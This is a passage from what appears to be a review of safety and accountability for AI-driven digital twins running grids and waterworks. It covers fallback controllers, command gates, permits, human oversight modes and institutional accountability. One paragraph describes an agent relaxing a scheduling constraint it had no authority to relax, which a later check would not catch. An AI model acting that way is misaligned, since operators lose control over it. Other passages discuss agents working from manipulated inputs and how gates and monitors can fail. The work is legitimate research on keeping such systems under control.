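To test the timing, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage would have exceeded its limit after 130.2. The switch came about nine milliseconds before the violation would have occurred, so the safeguard cut very little from the permitted range. The real network never triggered a switch in runs from 100 starting points. With only the solar panels connected, it brought the voltage to its target in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and this speed is the reason for using an advanced controller. In a further test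 with manipulated inputs, the module switched in time. All these results come from a simulator, although the power industry uses it.

Simplex needs a fallback that can keep the system safe whatever state the system is in when the fallback takes over. A car can stop and an aeroplane can circle, but a grid or a patient's treatment has to continue, so the fallback must keep it going, for example with droop control or a fixed dose. Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs, which allows more capable fallbacks, including neural networks. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented any collision.

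A shield corrects individual commands and leaves the advanced controller in charge. Researchers use shields particularly with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that pass on the safe command closest to the one requested. If the chlorine twin requests 1.8 milligrams per litre and the limit is 1.5, such a filter sends 1.5. Under Simplex, the twin would lose control of the dose after the same request. Zheng and colleagues suggest using both, with a shield for isolated bad commands and a switch for when the assumptions behind the advanced controller have failed. Either can be too strict, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that tighter rules also block harmless actions.

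### Independent protection layers

An enforced limit is most valuable when it does not share the twin's faults. In functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection in places such as chemical plants, an independent protection layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself, whatever has gone wrong in the control system or the other layers. At the waterworks, such a layer might be a second chlorine analyser wired to a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump at 2 milligrams per litre. The relay works without a model of the plant, and the twin cannot change its setting.

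The safeguards need to be independent, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the twin would order an overdose once in ten years, and the software gate and the relay each miss one overdose in 100. If the failures are independent, an overdose reaches the town 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Now suppose the twin, the gate and the relay all depend on one analyser, and its faults cause half the overdoses. Neither safeguard stops that half, so the town can expect an overdose about every 20 years.

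Many gates for twins would fail the engineers' test. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that gates for local power grids check a command against the same state estimate, network records and device settings that the AI agent used to choose it. When those data are wrong, the gate can approve a dangerous command for the same reason the agent proposed it. Simplex and shields have a similar weakness, because both depend on the monitor having the system's true state. Writing the gate's software separately does not solve the problem either. Xia cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

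Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's proposal is open to this criticism. They rightly call an agent with direct control of equipment a single point of failure, but they also want every agent in a fleet to consult the same twin, so that a rule change reaches all of them at once. An error in the twin would also reach all of them at once. The waterworks relay would still work, because it has its own analyser.

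### TwinGridShield

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, combines a list of permitted commands with a check on predicted effects, and proves what the combination guarantees. An AI agent built on a language model can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some of the demand, or do nothing. It has no credentials for operating the equipment itself. A gate first checks that the command is well formed, with real equipment and numbers in range. It then simulates the command in a twin of the grid. The predicted state has to lie in a safe set *S*, in which the network is still in one piece, no line carries more than its rating and every generator is within its limits. The amount of demand disconnected, both in total and at critical sites, must also stay within a budget. If *x* is the estimated state of the grid and *a* is the proposed action, the gate releases the command only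 if

*a* is well formed and f(*x*, *a*) ∈ *S*

where f(*x*, *a*) is the state that the twin predicts. Suppose two parallel lines carry 60 megawatts each and can each carry 100. A command to open one of them is perfectly well formed, but it would put 120 megawatts on the other, so the gate blocks it. The grid stays as it was, and a person or a separately certified controller receives a list of the limits that the command would have broken. A log records every decision. Each entry incorporates a digest of the one before, so a later change to an old entry is detectable.

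The proof that no released command can take the grid outside *S* rests on three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases, and the twin predicts exactly every quantity on which *S* depends. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in *S*. By the third assumption, the real state matches the predicted one, so it is also in *S*. By the first two, no other command can reach the equipment.

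Engineers can largely meet the first two assumptions by controlling access to the equipment. They can never fully meet the third, because every model simplifies and every measurement contains some error. The proof also takes the contents of *S* as given. Like GridOptions, TwinGridShield uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage levels, so a command that pushed a voltage out of bounds could pass. *S* also would not have protected the woman who climbed onto the transformer in Utah, because a transformer can be within all its electrical limits while somebody is standing on it. Zheng and colleagues consider writing safety rules a bottleneck, because the requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and the knowledge of experienced staff.

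When nobody approves individual commands, investigators have to question the people who chose the limits, and they need to know which limits were in force at the time. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley ask for records that would let an organisation restore the full state in which an agent made a decision and list every decision that a given limit affected.

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 junctions, five generators and 20 branches. A random command generator replaced the language model. In 500 trials representing normal operation, it had a 6 per cent chance of proposing something unsafe. In another 500, representing an agent working from manipulated inputs, the chance was 84 per cent. Rafy set these percentages for the experiment, so they do not show how often a real model would propose something unsafe.

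The second group of trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. All of them went through when there was no gate or only a format check. A filter on the wording of the inputs let 210 through. TwinGridShield released none, and it blocked no safe command in either group. It took less than half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases.

The experiment recorded no unsafe releases, but it labelled commands unsafe by the same rule that the gate used to block them. The rule was whether the model, given the same grid state and line ratings, predicted a state outside *S*, so only a programming error could have let an unsafe command through. If the model gave a line's rating as 100 megawatts when the line could carry only 80, a command that put 90 megawatts on it would count as safe, the gate would release it, and the test would record a success. Rafy accordingly presents the result as evidence that the program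 follows its own rule. That is worth establishing, but the statistical upper bound of 0.76 per cent on unsafe releases does not apply to a real grid. When Rafy made the loads or line ratings differ from those in the model, unsafe commands did get through.

### Safe steps that add up

Each of these trials tested one command on one snapshot of the grid, whereas a twin in service may issue thousands in succession. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a series of permitted actions can break a safety condition that none of them breaks alone, and that guards usually check each action without regard to the earlier ones. If a gate let a twin disconnect up to 2 per cent of a city's normal demand with each command, twenty commands could cut off 40 per cent. A gate that counted the running total could stop this, but only if somebody had set a limit on that total.

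Simplex deals with part of the problem. If the microgrid starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and the decision module allows only commands that lead to another such state, the microgrid stays safe however many commands are issued. Damare and colleagues prove this for their switching rule. A gate that checks only whether the next state is allowed lacks this guarantee, and would let the tank fill until closing the valve no longer helped.

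A gate can gain this protection by simulating several steps ahead. Before releasing a command, it checks that if the fallback took over straight afterwards, the system would reach a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. Hobbs and colleagues consider this more practical for complex systems than working out every safe state in advance. However, the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

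Looking ahead does not help with harm that builds up outside the quantities being simulated, such as wear on a transformer. For this, a twin needs a budget over time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a budget for a whole period into a limit for each step:

limit = remaining budget ÷ remaining steps

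Suppose a feeder may spend 24 minutes a day above a warning voltage, and its twin acts once an hour. The first hour's limit is one minute. As long as the twin obeys the rule, the limit can only stay the same or rise, because any unused time passes to the remaining hours. If the feeder stayed below the warning voltage for 23 hours, the rule would allow all 24 minutes in the last hour. The total would be within budget, but 24 minutes in a row might overheat equipment that could easily withstand one minute an hour. A budget like this therefore needs a separate cap on each step. Tomashevskiy's full method tightens the limit when conditions look riskier, but it bases this change on road traffic.

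The tests were all in simulated driving. Across four road layouts, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 for the learned driver without a shield to 0.0069 with one. This comparison does not show how much the budget added beyond the effect of a fixed limit. The guarantee also assumes that some action within the limit is always available, which may not be true in heavy traffic or on a grid that has just lost a power station.

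Researchers have done less on longer sequences of different actions. *Securing Agentic AI* mentions recent work that enforces hand-written rules about sequences while a system runs, but only for one agent at a time. It also finds that most benchmarks for AI agents contain no concrete policy to test against. Two twins could each obey their own limits and still cause a problem together. For example, a water company's twin might move its pumping to 2 a.m., when electricity is cheap, while a bus company's twin schedules charging for the same hour. If one transformer supplies both sites, it could overload, and a protective relay would prevent damage by cutting power to the pumps and the bus chargers.

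## The view that a twin's authority should change with conditions

Engineers usually decide in advance which of a twin's actions need approval and which limits apply to the rest, and those decisions hold in all conditions. In the twin that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid, for example, the same three tools need approval on a quiet night and during a storm. A third group of researchers wants the rules to change with conditions. The feeder twin might set export caps without approval on an ordinary afternoon, but only recommend them when half the meters have stopped reporting.

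One reason is that tasks differ. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared electricity grids with railways and air traffic control and concluded that there is no "one-size-fits-all" division of work between people and AI. Software can balance a load in milliseconds, while people are better placed to decide which district should lose power first.

The best division of authority for a single task can also change within an hour. Puneet Sharma and Christer Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its training data, but may act unpredictably when failures spread between networks in new ways. They add that people can also do badly in a crisis, because stress and too much information narrow their attention and distort their judgement, but that people are still better at interpreting context and making moral choices. A twin should therefore have more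 authority over tasks that are routine or too fast for a person, and less as the stakes, novelty or doubt increase.

Few systems work this way yet. The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) finds that current systems can test an action in the twin before carrying it out, but the conditions for acting are generally set in advance. It lists the adaptive allocation of authority as an open research question.

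### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways of combining AI with human oversight. The examples below apply their criteria to grids and waterworks.

| Mode | The person's role | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation | The task is routine or too fast for a person, and built-in limits and a fallback make it safe | Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds |
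| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt or override | Operation is steady, but the system might misread a physical fault | Scheduling maintenance for a water pump from its vibration |
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | An error could cause serious physical, social or environmental harm | Reconnecting a district after a blackout |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the thresholds for calling in a person | The event is unexpected, or the choice has political, legal or ethical consequences | Deciding which hospitals and districts get power first in a long outage |

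If the operator does nothing, an action goes ahead when the operator is on the loop but not when the operator is in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen would also weigh regulation and the operator's mental workload, and they expect one system to use several modes at once for different functions. In health care, they make approval the default. For robots that inspect water pipes, they recommend supervision, with approval for any decision that affects safety or continuity of supply.

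The four modes do not form a single scale from more freedom to less. Being in command means setting the goals and limits, which somebody has to do in the other three modes too. During a flood, a crisis team might give hospitals priority for water and let the twin open and close valves under that rule. The twin would have as much freedom over each valve as before.

Researchers also use the labels differently. In *Human-on-the-loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation*, Mazarei Saadabadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a campus that cuts its electricity use when the utility asks. A facility manager decides how far to reduce power in one building. The other buildings automatically match that building's comfort level, which measures where the indoor temperature lies within a permitted range. By Sharma and Pursiainen's definitions, this manager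 is closer to being in command than on the loop, because the manager sets the target. The software also keeps the manager's request within a permitted band and limits how fast the power can change, so the constraints apply to the manager as well as the machine.

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, offers a more exact way to choose a mode. The choice depends on how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how irreversible an error would be, and how long a person has to react. The main example is rescheduling power stations during the day, on a 15-minute cycle. This decision needs a lot of information, the next cycle can partly correct an error, and people have minutes to respond. Zhang and colleagues would let the agent work through the problem while a person checks it at selected stages, because an operator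 who had to digest a complete recommendation every 15 minutes would fall behind.

They would not let the agent run this task within fixed limits alone, because sometimes no schedule satisfies every constraint. Somebody then has to decide which constraint to relax, and an agent that did so would be using authority it had not been given. A later check might not detect this, because it would test the schedule against the relaxed constraint and the schedule would pass.

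Sharma and Pursiainen assign millisecond balancing to fully automated AI. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, keep their agents out of protection and frequency control, which work within milliseconds to seconds, because equipment for those jobs has to behave predictably and pass standard tests. Their position is safer for twins that contain language models. A task being too fast for a person is a reason to automate it, but a relay may do it better than a twin whose behaviour varies.

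They also propose treating an agent's level of autonomy like a protective relay setting, which engineers choose, test and record. Engineers would have to retest the setting whenever the agent's memory or tools changed, because it would no longer be the system they had approved. The evidence for giving an agent more authority should come from rare conditions, because a thousand hours of normal operation provide little evidence of how it would perform in an ice storm. The framework is conceptual, and Zhang and colleagues present the failures it describes as predictions for others to test.

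### Handing over control

When a twin loses authority, a person or another system has to take over. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines the transfer of control as a change in who operates a system's controls. One controller releases them and another takes them over, and the second step can include a confirmation. Because the controller may be a person or another external agent, a twin at a waterworks could hand its pumps to a simple automatic controller, as in the Simplex architecture, instead of calling an engineer.

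The specification sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A chlorine twin that displayed a dose from ten minutes ago would fail the first condition, and one that did not respond to the stop button would fail the second. If a broken connection prevents a system from receiving instructions, the specification classes it as out of control, even if the plant is running normally. It also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell whether a valve is open should not assume that the system is safe.

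A handover also takes time. ISO/IEC says that it should ideally happen within reasonable limits, which depend on the process. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews research on self-driving cars that distinguishes the takeover time, which runs from the request until the person starts driving, from the time budget, which is how long the person has before the automation disengages.

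The water tank described earlier fills at 3 centimetres a minute, and the water rises another 15 centimetres while the valve closes. If the twin alerts an operator when the tank has 60 centimetres to spare, 45 are available for the handover, which gives a time budget of 15 minutes. An operator who needs 20 minutes to log in and understand the problem will be too late, so the twin must either give the alert earlier or begin closing the valve itself.

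Closing the valve would put the tank in a safe state, which the specification defines as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The tank would not stay safe indefinitely, because the town would keep drawing water and eventually empty it. Engineers therefore have to work out both how to reach each safe state and how long it lasts.

An action may also be under way when the handover begins. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its work, and notes that both depend on whether the system aborts the current action, finishes the step or reverses what it has done. This choice matters more with physical equipment than with software. Aborting a pump's starting sequence after its outlet valve has opened could let water flow backwards through the pump.

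### Permits that lapse

Roy's SCOPE-DT, the permit scheme described earlier, is also a detailed proposal for changing a twin's authority. When a sensor, link or service fails, the twin loses authority only for the actions that can no longer meet their conditions.

Suppose a twin wants to speed up a pump that fills a water tower. The command might need all of the following:

- the pump's power supply is healthy AND the maintenance register shows nobody working on it
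- the fibre link OR the radio link to the pumping station works
- at least two of the tower's three level sensors, L1, L2 and L3, are working (a quorum)

Roy writes all three kinds of condition in the same way. A group of *n* dependencies passes if at least *k* of them are valid. For AND, *k* = *n*, for OR, *k* = 1, and for the quorum here, *n* = 3 and *k* = 2. The command has support only if every group passes.

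The permit lists the dependencies it relies on, each with a version number that goes up when that dependency's status changes. Suppose a permit relies on the power supply, the register, the fibre link, and sensors L1 and L2. If the radio link fails, the permit remains valid because it does not rely on the radio. If L1 fails, L2 and L3 still make a quorum, but the permit lapses because it names L1, and the twin has to obtain another that names L3 instead. If L2 then fails, only one sensor is left and the twin cannot obtain a permit. A pump elsewhere with its own sensors and links is unaffected.

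Repairing the sensors is not enough to restore the twin's normal authority. Suppose the twin had already sent the command to speed up the pump by 10 per cent when L2 failed, and no reply came back. If the twin sent the command again after the repair, the pump might speed up twice. Roy therefore attaches recovery duties to each incident. The sensors must supply fresh readings, and a person or system must establish how fast the pump is actually running. If the command took only partial effect, the recovery policy may require a correction, which needs a separate permit. Normal authority returns only after all the duties from every incident affecting the command are complete.

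Roy compared the scheme with four alternatives in the 288 simulated runs. The runs contained 74,719 proposed actions and eight kinds of incident, such as stale data, the loss of a quorum and several failures at once. The ranges below cover manufacturing, banking and insurance.

| Response to an incident | Unsafe actions carried out, % of proposals | Unaffected safe work completed, % | Authority restored too early, % of cases |
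|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate only the failed part | 10.84–12.39 | 94.83–95.13 | 10.64 |
| Follow the links from the failed part | 2.72–3.25 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Re-evaluate every action in full | 0.67–0.97 | 97.17–97.48 | 5.22 |
| SCOPE-DT | 0.66–0.94 | 96.35–96.69 | 0.93 |

A computer generated both the cases and the correct answers, and no operator or AI agent took part. Even under these conditions, full re-evaluation was about as safe as SCOPE-DT and slightly less disruptive. In six of the eight kinds of incident, the two methods had the same rates of unsafe actions and of completed work. In the other two, SCOPE-DT held back some extra actions as a precaution. When several things failed at once, this lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 2.05 to 1.96 per cent, but it also lowered the share of unaffected work completed from 95.36 to 91.97 per cent.

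SCOPE-DT's clearest advantage is that it rarely restored authority too early. However, Roy generated the restoration times from a separate recovery model for each method, so the gap between 0.93 and 5.22 per cent partly reflects the assumptions in those models. SCOPE-DT also appears faster, averaging at most 3.17 milliseconds for a network of 100,000 nodes, compared with more than 150 for full re-evaluation, but these figures come from a formula and not from timing the software.

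If the pump command also relied on a pressure gauge that nobody had listed, the gauge could fail and the permit would remain valid. Roy proposes using SCOPE-DT in hospitals, where it might hold one patient's transfer because the staffing record was out of date but let other transfers continue. Roy has not tested this use, which concerns managing beds rather than treatment.

### Confusion over who is in control

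The main objection to changing a twin's authority is that operators may lose track of it. An operator might come back from a break and assume the twin is running the pumps, when it switched to only giving advice half an hour ago and its recommendations are waiting on a screen. Or the operator might slow a pump by hand, unaware that the twin has regained authority, and the twin speeds it up again. Selective permits make this worse, because a waterworks with 40 pumps could have any combination of them under automatic control. Suspending all of the twin's authority is much easier to understand, but it leaves the operator to run all 40 pumps at once.

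Leyli-abadi and colleagues reply that people and AI can share control if they communicate in both directions. The operator must be able to see what the software is doing and when, and the software must receive the same information about the operator. They distinguish this joint control from two other arrangements. In one, the AI informs and suggests while a person carries out every action. In the other, the AI runs simple functions that the operator understands and combines, and the system returns to a lower level of automation when a fault occurs. They would introduce the more advanced arrangements only after the simplest has proved reliable, and GridOptions still offers only the simplest. Two-way communication is a sensible design requirement, but they have not tested whether it keeps operators from getting confused.

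The confirmation step in the ISO/IEC specification would help during handover. If the twin keeps control until the operator confirms, the pumps always have a controller. But a twin that has lost its sensors may not be fit to keep control while it waits, in which case the fallback has to take over first.

Designers can also make changes in authority less frequent. *GATE-DT* (2026), a scheme for twins in online retail, has four levels: no autonomous action, advice only, pre-approved low-risk actions, and wider autonomy within limits. When trust in the data falls, the system cuts the twin's authority at once. It restores authority one level at a time, and only after the evidence has stayed good for a sustained period. Without this delay, a twin could lose control of a pump 30 times an hour if a water-level sensor dropped out every two minutes.

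Zhang and colleagues propose withdrawing the agent at regular intervals and measuring whether staff take over in the time the process allows. They argue that these drills are needed because the agent's own performance figures would not show that staff had lost their skills.

A harder problem is that conditions tend to deteriorate in many places at once. A storm that stops meters from reporting across a region would narrow the authority of hundreds of feeder twins within a few minutes, just as the control room is receiving a surge of alarms. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that a stream of alerts can overwhelm operators, and they want systems to filter what they display. It would also help if a twin could lose authority without its work automatically passing to a person. Each feeder could instead switch to a fixed, cautious export cap, which would waste some solar power but give the operator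 time to deal with the most urgent feeders first.

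## The view that accountability has to be built into institutions

Suppose a water company uses a twin to control the pressure in its pipes, because less water leaks out at lower pressure. An operator could approve every change, a gate could keep every change within limits, and the twin could return to giving advice whenever a sensor failed. The company would still have to decide how much low pressure its customers should put up with to save water, and somebody would have to defend that decision to them. On the fourth view, organisations must settle in advance who gives such justifications and which forum, in Bovens's sense, can demand them.

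Three organisations share the work in this example. A vendor sells the software, which learns from experience how the network responds. A contractor tunes the software to the company's leakage target, and the company's operators run it.

### A saving at one district's expense

The company serves five districts of equal size. All the figures here are invented. The company has set the twin to minimise water loss. The gate allows pressure in any district to fall below 15 metres for up to an hour a day. (Engineers measure pressure by the height to which it would lift water in an open pipe.) One district is on a hill and has old pipes that leak badly, so lowering the pressure there saves the most water. The twin keeps pressure in that district close to the limit, and on 16 days a month it drops below 15 metres for an hour at peak demand.

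| | Water lost, megalitres a day (before → after) | Low pressure, hours a month (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four lower districts | 2.0 → 1.9 | 5 → 1 |
| The hill district | 4.0 → 2.6 | 5 → 16 |
| Whole company | 12.0 → 10.2 in total | 5 → 4 on average |

The company could truthfully report that it had cut losses by 15 per cent and that the average district now had less low pressure than before. But the hill now has three times as much low pressure as before and accounts for nearly four-fifths of the saving. Every setting passed the gate, and an operator approving them one at a time would have seen only an ordinary hour-long dip in pressure.

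Ben Daya, Audy and Ben Daya (2026) describe in *Beyond Compliance* how a similar pattern could arise at a port. A twin that allocates berths might improve the port's average turnaround while keeping small shipping operators waiting, and a delay that a large carrier can absorb may ruin a small one. Wu and Lin (2025), in *The Governance Conundrum of Digital Twins*, warn that a city twin built on historically biased data may disadvantage some communities. If the pressure twin learned from complaints, for instance, a district that had stopped complaining would look satisfied. These examples are hypothetical, and the documented harms that Ben Daya and colleagues draw on come largely from other algorithms, such as facial recognition, so there is little direct evidence yet of how often twins treat people unequally.

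### Whether anybody is responsible

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes the classic argument that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. An operating manual normally passes this control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do in normal use. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible for the result. Otherwise, the user is responsible.

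A learning machine upsets this arrangement by changing its own rules after delivery. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might prove that waiting times will eventually approach an optimum, but could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Some of these systems learn by trial and error, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Matthias argues that an expert cannot always check their decisions either, because people use such machines where no expert is available, or where the machine is too fast for its supervisor or has more information.

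The pressure twin seems to fit this description. The vendor can say that the software learned about the hill after delivery, the contractor that it tuned the software to the company's specification, and the operators that nobody could tell them in advance what pressure the twin would choose. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society usually shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance, but in this case the people on the hill bear it.

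However, the argument is weaker in this case. If trial and error makes mistakes unavoidable, mistakes of some kind are foreseeable, and the company chose to let a learning system run its pipes anyway. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. A water company does have alternatives, such as keeping to a fixed pressure schedule, or letting the software learn in a simulator and freezing the result before installing it. The gate also restores part of what the manual used to provide, because anyone who read its rules could foresee that one district might get an hour of low pressure every day, even though nobody could foresee each setting.

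Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. One argument is that a machine has no right to act freely on its own account, so a user who puts it to work lends it their own right to act. The user becomes responsible at that point, before the machine has done anything. The water company would then be responsible for the twin's choices, however surprising. Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. That objection is strong for a night operator but much weaker for a company that chose the system and benefits from it.

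Other philosophers accept the gap but divide it into several. Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. Whether an organisation can explain its decisions to the public is a separate question, because the company can owe the hill's residents an explanation even if nobody in it deserves blame.

### Many hands, and the nearest pair

Matthias describes cases in which nobody has enough control, but in organisations it is more common for many people to have some. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recalls four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996, all of which could apply to the pressure twin. The best known is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also raises. The vendor's engineers wrote the rule that trades pressure against leakage, the contractor set its weights and the company's board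 set the target, so no single decision put the burden on the residents of the hill. The vendor can also dismiss a mistake as a bug, as though nobody were responsible for software faults. The company can blame the computer by telling residents that "the system" lowered their pressure. Finally, the vendor can keep ownership of the code under a licence that disclaims responsibility for what the code does.

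Nissenbaum illustrated the problem of many hands with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had contributed to it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to determine. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost (2016), in *Patient safety and the problem of many hands*, think the same problem is a neglected reason why health care has struggled so much to stop injuring patients.

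The problem of many hands needs a different remedy from Matthias's gap, because there are responsible people to find. Thompson, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes an independent investigation that identifies both what individuals did and what was wrong with the structure they worked in. Specific people then become overseers who must monitor the structure and change it where necessary. At the water company, the investigation might find that nobody had ever compared the districts, and the company could make one director responsible for doing so every month. If service on the hill suffered again, that director could not use the excuse that somebody else had tuned the weights. Thompson would appoint overseers after a failure, but a new twin needs one from its first day.

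Without such an investigation, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over it.

Elish's main example from the energy industry is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and a tank the operators used as a guide stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the blockages where the trouble began and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers nevertheless blamed "human error", meaning the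 operators' error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish relies on selected headlines and reports, mostly American, so the case shows that blame can be misplaced in this way but not how often it is. In Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the overdoses unless patients reported pain. The contrast supports Thompson's argument for investigating before assigning blame.

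Suppose the top floors of a building on the hill lose their water during a fire. The twin's log records that an operator accepted the pressure setting at 5.40 that afternoon, but not that a contractor chose the weights eight months earlier. An inquiry that had only this log would probably blame the operator.

The way organisations describe and test a twin can have the same effect. Ninan and Soman (2026), in *Narratives of Digital Twins*, analysed 75 academic publications on infrastructure twins and found that their narratives implicitly assign roles to institutions. A brochure that calls the pressure twin "decision support", for example, makes the operator the decision-maker, regardless of what the operator can do in practice. Elish notes that under the certification rules an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then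 goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A hospital that accepted a dosing twin because it always raised an alarm in time would put its nurses in the same position.

### Skeptical intelligence

Ben Daya and colleagues want organisations to keep questioning a twin while it runs. In their framework, called skeptical intelligence, the organisation treats the twin's outputs as claims that may be wrong and has three continuing tasks: validation, detection and deliberation.

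Validation means checking whether the model, its data and its objectives are still good enough for the decisions that depend on them. The organisation sets thresholds for how far the twin may diverge from reality, and a sustained breach triggers a review, so staff cannot keep dismissing the divergence as noise. The water company might order a review whenever measured pressure differed from the prediction by more than 2 metres on five days in a month. An assumption log records what the model leaves out, which proxies it uses and what they stand for, and its objectives. One entry might be that a litre saved counts the same wherever the twin saves it. An official called the Cognitive Governor keeps the log, including every past version, and leads the reviews.

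A threshold of this kind would not help people on the hill, because the twin could predict the pressure there perfectly and still keep lowering it. Detection is meant to find this sort of harm by breaking results down by group and place. It does not rely on complaints, because people with little influence often lack the means to complain effectively. A Bias and Impact Auditor would compare the five districts, find the 16 hours, and trace them to the objective in the assumption log.

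During deliberation, a governance committee, or "confidence panel", decides how to respond. It receives a file of evidence that people outside the technical team can understand and challenge, and representatives of those affected take part. The panel has the power to revise the twin's objectives, and the twin's technical owner must then carry out the revision. A decision journal records the options, evidence and reasons, and an external reviewer periodically checks whether one party has captured the process.

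Residents may know things that no sensor records, such as which neighbours run a dialysis machine at home and need a dependable water supply. They also have a claim to contest the system's objective. *Beyond Compliance* warns of "capability erosion", in which a system offers people formal ways to take part while leaving them less able to influence anything. For example, everyone on the hill may be allowed to submit an online complaint form, but almost nobody can use it if it asks for their water pressure in metres.

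Suppose the panel limits low pressure to 6 hours a month in any district, and total losses rise from 10.2 to 10.8 megalitres a day, which cancels a third of the saving. Customers in the other districts help pay for that water and can reasonably ask why. No test of the model can show that 6 hours is the right limit, so the panel has to give reasons that both groups can examine, and either may still disagree.

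Ben Daya and colleagues base their framework on a literature review. They screened 2,731 records, included 33 studies, and added 45 works of theory, policy and method that they selected for the purpose. The review reasonably supports their claim that existing rules, such as risk-management standards, seldom oblige anyone to question a system's objectives, but it cannot show that their framework would do better. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework in operation, and they plan a trial at a port. They also expect some organisations to lack the staff or data for it, and they recognise that powerful parties may control what evidence the panel sees.

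Another weakness is that the design responds to a problem of many hands by creating six kinds of role. The company would still need one named director, as Thompson suggests, to answer for whether the whole arrangement works. A panel that the company appoints and pays for is also a weak forum for judging the company, so the hill's residents would still need a regulator that could demand the journal and impose consequences.

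### What 99 urban twins show

To support their emphasis on institutions, Ben Daya and colleagues cite a study of 99 urban twins. They say it found that governance capacity and the involvement of public authorities were better predictors than technical maturity of which twins would scale up. Hiller, Mansour and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the study itself, *Mapping Urban Digital Twins Across Regions*. They infer that progress depends as much on organisation, governance, common frameworks and data as on technology, and they make no causal claims. They assembled the sample in mid-2024, mainly from websites and publications. Three-quarters of the twins were European, and in most cases the researchers could not inspect the twin itself.

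The counts give the institutional view some support. Where the local authority was closely involved, 19 of 35 twins (54 per cent) were in regular operation, compared with 24 of the other 64 (38 per cent). Technical maturity made almost no difference. Of the 54 twins that used real-time data or two-way links, 44 per cent were in operation, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. But even in a random sample, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for authority involvement about one time in ten. A city may also take charge of a twin because the twin already works.

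Putting a twin into operation does not make anyone accountable for it. Only 15 of the 99 twins had two-way links with the physical city, and none was fully autonomous, so most of these cities could still assign duties before their twins began to act. In Differdange, Luxembourg, the research institute developing the twin was also operating it when Hiller and colleagues held their interviews. In Zurich, one department ran the servers, another managed the data and a third handled the 3D applications. Either arrangement may suit a planning tool, but if the twin started to control traffic lights or valves, the city would have to decide who answered for the twin's goals.

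### Separate timetables for goals and actions

A panel that meets once a month can decide what a twin should aim for and what limits it must respect, and leave single actions to the twin, its gate and the operators. It could not examine each action, because a twin that adjusts a valve every 15 minutes makes 2,880 decisions in 30 days. The reviews in *Beyond Compliance* run on a similarly slow timetable. Some are scheduled, such as a yearly audit of assumptions, and others follow when anomalies accumulate, conditions change or somebody raises a credible concern.

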